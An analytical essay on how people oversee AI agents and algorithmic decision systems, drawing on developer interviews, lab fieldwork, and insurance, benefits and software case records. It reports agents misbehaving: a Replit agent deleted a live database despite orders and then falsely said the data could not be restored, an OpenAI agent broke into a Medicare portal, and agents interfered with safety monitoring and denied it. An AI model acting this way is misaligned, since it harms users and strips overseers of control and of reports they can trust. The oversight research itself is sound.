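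The same person can therefore improve a poor system and damage a good one without her skill or diligence changing. When a system is right nine times in ten, her overrides help only if she is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold rises as systems improve, which gives some support to firms that want people to intervene less often. Applying it mechanically would be a mistake, however, because it treats all errors as equally serious. A payables manager who holds up nine genuine invoices to stop six forged ones causes more errors than she prevents, but she probably saves the firm money.

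## Interviews and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

Developers who supervise coding agents do most of that work before the agent starts and after it finishes, and rarely watch it in between. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. In an interview, people can explain why they approved something without reading it, which a log of approvals cannot record, but they may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

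### How developers supervise coding agents

| Oversight work | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Listed things the agent must never delete; kept a file of standing instructions in the project; tried agents out in a sandbox, an isolated test environment | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some never changed its default settings |
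| Planning with the agent | Drafted and corrected a plan together; split the work into pieces they could test separately; sometimes wrote the core of the code themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Watching it work | Glanced at the agent's log; grew suspicious when a run took unusually long | Corrections midway often failed, so some stopped the agent and started again |
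| Reviewing afterwards | Went through the changed files; ran tests; asked another AI model to judge the result | They had to read large amounts of code that they had not written |

The stages partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what developers did before, during and after a run. But participants had practical reasons to put so much effort into planning, which can save more time on repairs than it takes. One described agents that make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

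Much of the work of supervising agents does not look like oversight to anyone else. One developer constantly revises his file of standing instructions and considers it his most important asset. His manager would see only an edited text file, and a firm that counts finished tasks or completed reviews would give him no credit for these revisions.

Some developers also had little say over the limits. One had to ask another team to connect the agent to his project, and he did not choose the model it ran on. He still had to review the code the agent wrote, and said he was sometimes stricter with it than with a colleague's.

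In serious software, participants usually gave the agent small tasks, often lasting a minute or less, so they had less reason to watch it. Their habits may not suit an agent that works for hours. Reviewing the agent's work took far more effort. One developer spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organized just to change a font size. Reviewers who ask an agent to fix one mistake may have to reread everything, because it can change other parts of the program too. One participant reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on him to know exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" when she only needs a demonstration.

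### Shortcuts in review

Since reading everything takes so long, developers look for something quicker to check. Some judge the plan and assume the agent followed it. One participant said he reads the plan and the final result but doesn't care what the agent does in between. This can work when the agent keeps to its plan, but participants complained that agents drift from their instructions.

Others treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer asks the agent to run the tests and show him the results, because the results are easier to review than the code. Another said he could ignore the code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that code can pass its tests and still break a requirement.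 If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

Developers also skim. One looks over the names and inputs of new functions and asks the agent whether the ones that seem out of place are needed. An engineering manager asks the agent to draw a diagram of how data moves through a large change, so that he can see whether the main parts connect properly. This may save him an hour, but he is checking the agent's work with a diagram that the same agent drew.

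Trusting the agent because the subject is unfamiliar may be the riskiest shortcut. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". He had the authority, the information and apparently the time to reject the code, but he lacked the skill to judge it. The engineering manager gives the same request to two agents and feels more confident when they agree. Their agreement is useful evidence if they tend to make different mistakes, but training on similar data would make it much weaker.

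Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That fairly describes how developers experience the work, but the interviews cannot show which shortcuts are safe. To find out, researchers would need to examine the code the participants approved and count the errors they missed when using each shortcut.

### A right answer by the wrong method

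Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a case in which someone did check the agent's steps. They did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, including Claude Code, on ordinary research tasks.

One task used tracking data from videos of fruit flies. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates each fly's average speed in both conditions and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the margin of error that the test allowed, and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded.

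If five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimeters per second when the light comes on, the average increase is 3. An agent that measures only one fly gets the right answer if it happens to choose the middle one, but with the next set of videos it may choose the fastest and overstate the effect by two-thirds. Measuring one fly also doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know to judge whether the light has a reliable effect.

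The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. To notice it, a reviewer needed a record of the agent's steps, time to read the record, and the knowledge that biologists first average each fly's data separately. A software engineer reading the same record might have seen code that ran without errors. An administrator who saw only the test score would have had no reason to look further.

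Reading such records can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used a faster check on a different task, in which the agent classified the flies' leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and checked that one rose as the other fell. A graph like this can expose a badly wrong analysis in seconds, but it can miss small errors. For example, when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one that counts from 0 and another that counts from 1, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

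These researchers were testing agents, so it was their job to find faults. Scientists who use an agent to finish a paper have less reason to question a convenient result. Passi and Singh also do not report how often agents took such shortcuts, so the case shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Responsibility without authority

Passi and Singh argue that companies and policymakers rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the means to do it. Users get pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because these are easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done. But users who can't tell what the agent is doing won't know when to pause it. If their employer also adds reviewing to a full workload, they can become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

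Passi and Singh therefore recommend that deployers assign authority and resources along with responsibility. An organization should specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun, inspect its records and contest a result before anyone relies on it. It should give these people time, training and staff, treat reviewing as part of their job, and decide what expertise the review requires. At the payables firm, the manager would need the right to hold a payment run, hours in her week for checking, and access to someone who knows what the goods normally cost.

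Passi and Singh want deployers to adopt an agent only if they get access to logs and the right to an independent review. They also want deployers to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, which under their definition could include a correct number reached by an unacceptable method. They recommend team review procedures and organization-wide audits so that oversight does not depend on the individual user.

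The laboratory example supports only part of this argument. Ryo mainly needed expertise and a usable record, and nothing suggests that he lacked the authority to reject an agent's result. Bank employees provide better evidence about missing authority. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management, including five bank employees who tell customers whether an automated system has approved their loans. A 21-year-old banker said that customers ask her why the system refused them, although she did not make the decision. A loan officer could not explain why two people in very similar situations got different answers.

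Two of the five were branch managers. They described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical costs or natural disasters, and they thought the system had misjudged these cases. Even as managers, they had few ways to add the missing facts or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for decisions that the system makes. The six physicians in the study kept the right to decide, so they had authority over the decisions they answered for.

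In other workplaces, people could depart from the system but had to justify it. A recruiting director said that going against the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". A young crew member at a chain described a weekly visitor who checks whether staff follow the scheduling software. Nobody seems to have asked the crew whether the software's schedules were any good.

These systems scored loans, recommended options and assigned shifts, so they were not AI agents in the sense used here. The interviews are also older than the paper, since material from the same sessions appeared in a 2024 publication. An agent that drafts and sends a loan refusal might spare the banker an awkward conversation, but the customer would still want a person to explain the decision.

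### Three months of reviewing conversations

Overseers may also work carefully but change almost nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight student tutors on a university statistics course. The course offered its 159 students an AI chat assistant for discussing exercises. Each tutor had to read and comment on at least five anonymized conversations a week, in addition to teaching tutorials and grading homework. The assistant was a chatbot, but people also commonly supervise agents by reviewing a sample of their work afterward.

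Tutors soon found the job repetitive. They did not know whether their comments had any effect, and for most of the course the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them. The tutors discussed the reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings. One said that reviewing took time "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. Some enjoyed what they learned from the conversations, and one felt empowered when commenting on the assistant's bad behavior.

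In week nine, the researchers changed the reviewing software so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

Tutors liked the filter and the discussion page best. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, and the other's rating did not change. But all except one rated the job as no more connected to other people than before, even though several praised the new sense of community. Tutors were still unsure whether their reviews mattered. All the changes arrived at once, about three weeks before the end of the course, and no group kept the old software, so the study cannot separate the changes' effects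 from one another or from late-term pressures. It also did not test whether tutors found more of the assistant's errors.

Better software could not settle what the tutors were supposed to look for. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise, whichever tutor is reading makes the choice. The payables firm would have the same difficulty if it told staff to look for "unusual" invoices without saying whether a 10% price increase was unusual.

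The tutors' comments led to one change in three months, so the tutors had very little causal power, one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. An employer that wants people to keep reading carefully should show them, every week or two, what it has corrected because of their comments.

### Supervising agents in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, to study people who supervised an AI agent outside software development. The records come from a randomized experiment in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers, all remote gig workers whose pay depended on the number of chats they completed. About half supervised an agent that handled standard requests while they continued to answer other customers themselves.

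The workers could take over from the agent at any time, but the company also used an algorithm to monitor the conversations and call them in. Of 11,069 supervised chats, workers took over 12.3% on their own initiative. The algorithm called them into another 52.7%, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone. The algorithm therefore prompted roughly four in five human interventions.

The success of these interventions depended on what triggered them. When the algorithm found that a request exceeded the agent's abilities, customers gave about the same ratings as in similar chats that people had handled from the start. When it detected frustration or doubt, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers also replied more slowly in those chats, wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. They did better when they chose to step in themselves, although ratings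 still fell by 0.52 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that workers had given up on customers who were already angry, and that earlier intervention would help. This is plausible, but the researchers compared matched chats and could not randomly assign frustration, so some customers may have been harder to satisfy whoever answered. Pay is another possible explanation, since the scheme appears to have rewarded quality only in chats that workers handled from start to finish. Those chats received slightly higher ratings after the agent was introduced, which the researchers attribute to workers having more attention for them. Interviews with the workers could have helped choose between these explanations, but the paper reports none.

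### What hospital managers saw

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital group that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. Managers and specialists described the software very differently. It proposed doses that specialists could adjust, so it was a decision aid, not an agent.

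Planning became 15% faster, and administrators were delighted. But one of the dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans, had stopped drafting three or four alternatives by hand and often settled for one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning without the software. A couple of them tried it at the researchers' request and took longer than they used to. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they no longer use, although the exercise was informal and the paper gives no timings.

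Some staff practiced manual planning skills on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another organized a weekly contest to guess the software's output. When someone proposed giving everyone time for manual practice, an administrator replied that it would be hard to justify when the department was 15% faster. Practice was therefore left to individuals, although the hospital would depend on those skills if the software failed.

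The administrator was being reasonable, since Ehsan and colleagues report no increase in errors and the plans were slightly better than before. An executive who sees faster work and good results needs another measure, such as occasionally timing staff as they make a plan without the software, to notice that their own ability is declining.

### Whose view is missing

A small set of interviews can reveal how people work, but it gives a poor estimate of how many work that way. A random sample of 17 developers would have about an 83% chance of including someone who used a certain shortcut if 10% of developers used it, and a 29% chance if 2% did. The real samples were not random, so even these figures are optimistic. Still, one honest account of releasing code in an unfamiliar language proves that it happens in an experienced team.

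The studies that agree with one another may also be less independent than they look, because Samir Passi co-wrote the developer interview study, the laboratory study, the hospital study, and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues on how oversight degrades the overseer. His interpretation may well be right, but researchers with different expectations might have asked other questions.

Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble than their participants did. That seems likely for judging code, though junior employees may also have fewer permissions and so less opportunity to do harm. Few studies have examined this. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports on 20 developers whom researchers observed doing their own tasks, which makes the findings less dependent on memory. But the researchers chose people with enough experience to judge an agent's output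 critically. At the hospital, participants thought newer staff were most likely to have a false sense of security, but the two least experienced dosimetrists attended only workshops and did not give individual interviews.

Managers appear in these interviews more often than the people who set permissions. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reports interviews with five people, including a chief technology officer, an engineering manager and a team lead. The engineering manager and the team lead, both from larger teams, reported clear guidelines for using AI, while the other three had informal arrangements or no explicit rules. Larger teams may have clearer rules, or people who manage others may rate the rules more highly. Interviewing an engineer from one of the larger teams could have helped show which explanation is right.

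The largest gap is the lack of interviews with the people who buy and configure the systems. The developer who had to ask another team for his agent could not say why that team chose the agent's model and settings, and nobody interviewed that team. Lee and colleagues also did not interview any of the people who decided to install the loan software. Researchers could learn much more from a single incident if they interviewed the user, the administrator and the executive who set the targets, then compared their accounts with the agent's log. Many firms would refuse to take part in such a study. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted more participants from outside Microsoft, but developers elsewhere hesitated because of confidentiality agreements and competition between companies.

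## Case records of sign-off in insurance, public benefits and software

Lawsuits, leaked documents and incident reports can reveal instructions that an organization never meant outsiders to read. In the cases below, people with a recognized right to refuse rarely had much influence over the result, because someone else had already decided what evidence they saw, how much time they had or what target they had to meet. The insurance and benefits cases involve older systems that match codes or calculate scores, while the software cases involve AI agents.

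| Case | Who held formal authority | What they could see | How long they had | What happened to people who disagreed | Who set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Company doctors | Batches of claims, without patient files | 1.2 seconds per denial on average | Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected few to do so | Executives, with the legal department's consent |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Physician reviewers | Patient records and a predicted discharge date | One case manager had 27 patients to prepare, and 40 in a busy week | Supervisors questioned staff who asked for longer stays | Executives at naviHealth and its parent company |
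| Poland's profiling of the unemployed | Job center clerks | Answers to a fixed questionnaire and the resulting category | Reportedly too little to reconsider a case | Clerks reportedly feared trouble with supervisors | Central government |
| Replit's coding agent | The customer | The agent's messages | None, since the deletion came first | His order to change nothing had no technical force | Replit, through the product's design |

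### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, reviewed claims. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal along with many others. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

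Cigna's internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. For requests to approve treatment in advance, the company's dashboards listed four minutes per case, according to a later article that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have kept about 60 doctors busy full-time for those two months. But three doctors signed about 264,000 PxDx denials between them in two months of early 2022.

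The speed was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the work, said Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that Cigna would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. If a doctor had opened each file, refusing these claims would probably have cost more than it saved.

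Control therefore lay mainly with the people who maintained the list. When they added the nerve test, the outcome changed for every claim that didn't match, no matter which doctor signed. Bovens and Zouridis describe the same shift of control to system designers in the Dutch student grants office. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx recalled thinking it might be in a legal gray zone, but the legal department approved it. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who resisted the pace expected in other kinds of review, was threatened with dismissal.

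Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got a real review of his own claim only from outside Cigna. The insurer had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his file and found the test justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

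Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody loses care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson said the program pays automatically when a claim carries the correct codes. That may well be true, and the reporters could not establish how many claims PxDx approves. But it does not explain what a doctor can examine in 1.2 seconds when the codes don't match.

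A class action filed in California in July 2023 accuses Cigna of refusing claims without the individual review that state law requires. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support a claim for wrongly denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors on the point. Patients are at a disadvantage in such disputes because they cannot tell from a signed refusal whether the doctor opened the file.

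By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, the step that would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Earlier orders set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

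### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

Cigna's time limit applied to the doctors who signed, but at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, the pressure was on the staff who prepared cases for the doctors. NaviHealth manages nursing home stays for several insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American health program for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database to estimate how long the stay will last.

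Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for STAT, a health news site, in a series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They found that case managers collected the medical records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more care or recommended ending payment. A physician reviewer made the final decision. In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%.

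UnitedHealth says that it did not apply this target to individual patients. But each patient who stays longer than estimated uses up some of the case manager's allowance. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with an estimated stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, their stays would total 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. An association of nursing homes described a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2-day stay the algorithm had predicted. Unless other patients left early, one patient like this would use more than three times the case manager's allowance.

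Staff who asked for longer stays had to explain why, and supervisors suggested retraining for those who asked repeatedly. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload. Some former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

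The physicians did not always correct for this pressure. In 2021, staff complained that one reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care, and a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company trains its physicians to read every document and that he or she knew of no such complaint. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the length-of-stay target was one of several performance measures.

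Rising denials are weaker evidence against the algorithm than they seem. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) told UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance company, in a July 2026 letter that its denial rate for nursing facilities had more than doubled in the two years after the naviHealth purchase. They also cited federal findings that it refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, according to a sworn statement in the lawsuit described next. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate was therefore high even where this algorithm wasn't used, which suggests that the company's incentives and coverage policies matter at least as much.

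Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The company's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide claims, and the surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept that promise. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to produce the source code. The pay and evaluation records are probably more useful than the code for establishing who had control.

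In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review the company had promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defense based on the premiums it filed with regulators, and the plaintiffs object that it is too late to do so. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Neither this court nor the one in California has decided whether a doctor's signature is enough to make the decision the doctor's own.

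### Poland's clerks

From 2014, Polish job centers sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and an algorithm calculated the profile. HIIG, a German research institute, notes that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, the clerk had to choose the person's main obstacle to returning to work from a list of 22. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

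Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system. They reportedly lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. These problems call for different remedies, since smaller caseloads would help clerks who lack time but not those who fear a reprimand or assume the computer is right.

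The rate might also understate the clerks' influence. Like the court officials who adjust the information behind a risk score, a clerk could steer the interview toward a different profile without leaving a record. Even so, a rate this low is hard to reconcile with regular independent judgment. If clerks had thought that just one person in ten was in the wrong profile, they would have left at least nine in ten of those people where they were.

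The clerks did not write the questions or the scoring. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that central authorities promoted the tool as transparent and uniform, but the law said little more than that there would be three profiles with different kinds of support. It did not specify how people would be assigned to them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace the behind-the-scenes decisions that shaped the algorithm. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* argues that such tools often escape scrutiny because they look purely technical. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to the profiling's weak legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the profiling the following year.

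Another Polish system lets the person affected dispute its results. When the e-WUŚ database shows that a patient has no health insurance, she can sign a statement that this is wrong and then has two weeks to produce evidence, such as pay slips. GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, says that this works well in most cases but can fail migrants and homeless people who lack the necessary documents. A patient usually knows better than a clerk whether she has a job, and she has a strong reason to speak up.

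### What override and reversal rates prove

An override rate covers every case but does not show which decisions were wrong. A reversal rate on appeal is based on a second opinion, but it covers only the decisions that people appealed. Investigators often have just one of these figures, and both are easy to misread.

According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. That figure covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show how many of all its denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 50 patients appeal, and all 50 win. If those 50 refusals were wrong, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 950 were correct. Some appeals may also succeed because they include new documents, not because the original refusal was wrong.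 Federal inspectors examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and judged that 13% should have been approved. That sample covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so it does not give UnitedHealthcare's error rate, but it shows how much the share of denials that were wrong can differ from the share of appeals that succeed.

The same mistake appears in popular accounts of the lawsuit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts about an AI system with a 90% error rate. That number comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which bases it on reversed appeals. Still, a reversal rate near 100% means that, in the cases patients contested, the first reviewer's approval of a refusal was almost no evidence that the refusal would survive a second review.

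Override rates also depend on which proposal the auditor compares with the final decision. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days, the case manager asks for ten more, and the physician refuses. The physician has overruled a colleague but followed the algorithm. An auditor who counted disagreements between physicians and case managers might therefore report vigorous oversight even if the final decisions rarely differed from the algorithm's predictions.

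Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial is easier to interpret than any of these rates. It covers all the denials in the period, not just those that patients complained about, and no one can read a medical file that quickly. However, it doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. Finding that out would require independent doctors to review the full files for a random sample of denials.

### Replit, Amazon and the extra approver

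The person in charge of an AI agent may never get a decision to sign off on. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

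Lemkin had the right to forbid the deletion and had done so in writing, but his instruction was only text in a conversation. Replit's design still gave the agent access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases protects customers even when they are not paying attention, so it does more to control the agent than another warning or confirmation would.

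After a series of outages, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, according to press reports in 2026. Amazon has disputed accounts that blamed AI for the outages. If Amazon is right, a rule aimed at AI-assisted changes would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

Whether such a rule gives the senior engineer control or only adds a queue depends largely on her workload. If she receives more changes than she has time to read, she must either delay the rest or approve them after a glance. Her seniority would not solve this. One of the Cigna doctors, who had been a medical director for more than 30 years, signed over 63,000 PxDx denials in two months.

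A senior approver gains control if she can see what the first reviewer could not, such as how a change will affect other services, and can refuse without being held responsible for the delay. She gains more if she can also restrict what agents may do throughout a service, since one good decision then covers many later changes. The reports show that Amazon added an approval step, but not that control moved to senior engineers. To show that, Amazon would need to publish how often senior engineers rejected or substantially altered a change, and how many faulty changes they still approved.

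The rule also depends on engineers declaring which changes involved AI. Where AI tools write most of the code, honest declarations would send nearly every change to the senior engineers. Other engineers would then have a good reason to interpret "AI-assisted" narrowly, especially before a deadline.

### When the affected party learns last

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government had no role in supervising the agent, and according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), it did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

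During those months, Australian officials could not check what the agent had taken, warn anyone or decide for themselves whether the effects were minor. They had formal authority over the portal but lacked the information to exercise that authority. A company that deploys agents may have excellent internal reviewers and still leave outsiders who bear the risk with no way to oversee the agents. Incident rules can help by setting a deadline for telling the affected party and naming the employee who must do it.

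ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two other recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to interfere with the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The people who wrote the instructions had apparently not asked for this, so a record of who instructed the agent would identify someone who had authorized much less than the agent did. Because an agent can also give a false account of its actions, an overseer needs records that the agent did not write.

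Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 published cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly or not yet finished investigating later cases, so the count doesn't show that its agents behaved worst then. OpenAI also decides what to publish, and a company that looks harder and discloses more will appear to have worse agents than one that discloses little.

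### Why failures fill the files

Nearly every case in this section became known because something went wrong. Investigators, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers start from a harm and work backward to the person who approved the action. When a reviewer refuses a bad action, there is usually no harm to investigate, report or sue over.

Suppose reviewers at one firm stop 95 of 100 dangerous actions, while reviewers at another stop only five. Investigators will have five failures to examine at the first firm and 95 at the second. The files may look much the same, each describing a hurried person who approved a plausible request they should have refused. Someone who reads a few files from each firm could easily conclude that human review fails at both. Only the number of dangerous actions that reviewers refused would distinguish the firms, and a firm has that number only if it records refusals and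 later checks whether they were justified.

The selection of cases can also make reviewers look more effective than they are. A vendor's customer stories tend to feature the employee who caught the problem, and a manager may credit a reviewer with preventing harm when the refused action would have been harmless. The former naviHealth employees who spoke to reporters may have been unhappier than those who didn't, though the internal documents support much of what they said. Records that a company keeps for every case, such as Cigna's scorecards, are less prone to selection bias because nobody chose the cases for their outcome.

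One documented intervention came in time, at least at first. In July 2022, naviHealth moved to end payment for the nursing care of Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. His wife Gloria appealed to a contractor that settles Medicare coverage disputes. It ruled in her favor, and did so again after naviHealth issued a second denial, so her husband could stay both times. Neither she nor the contractor was part of naviHealth or the insurer, so no performance target applied to them, and she could see that he wasn't ready to go home.

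Gloria Bent received a third denial a few days after winning her second appeal, and this time she lost the appeal. Her husband came home with a fever, and the next morning the family could barely wake him. He spent three weeks in the hospital with bacterial meningitis and died the following March. The reporting does not establish that a longer stay would have prevented the infection, and naviHealth declined to discuss the case without a privacy waiver. Bent later testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. The public would probably never have heard about her first two appeals if she had also won the third.
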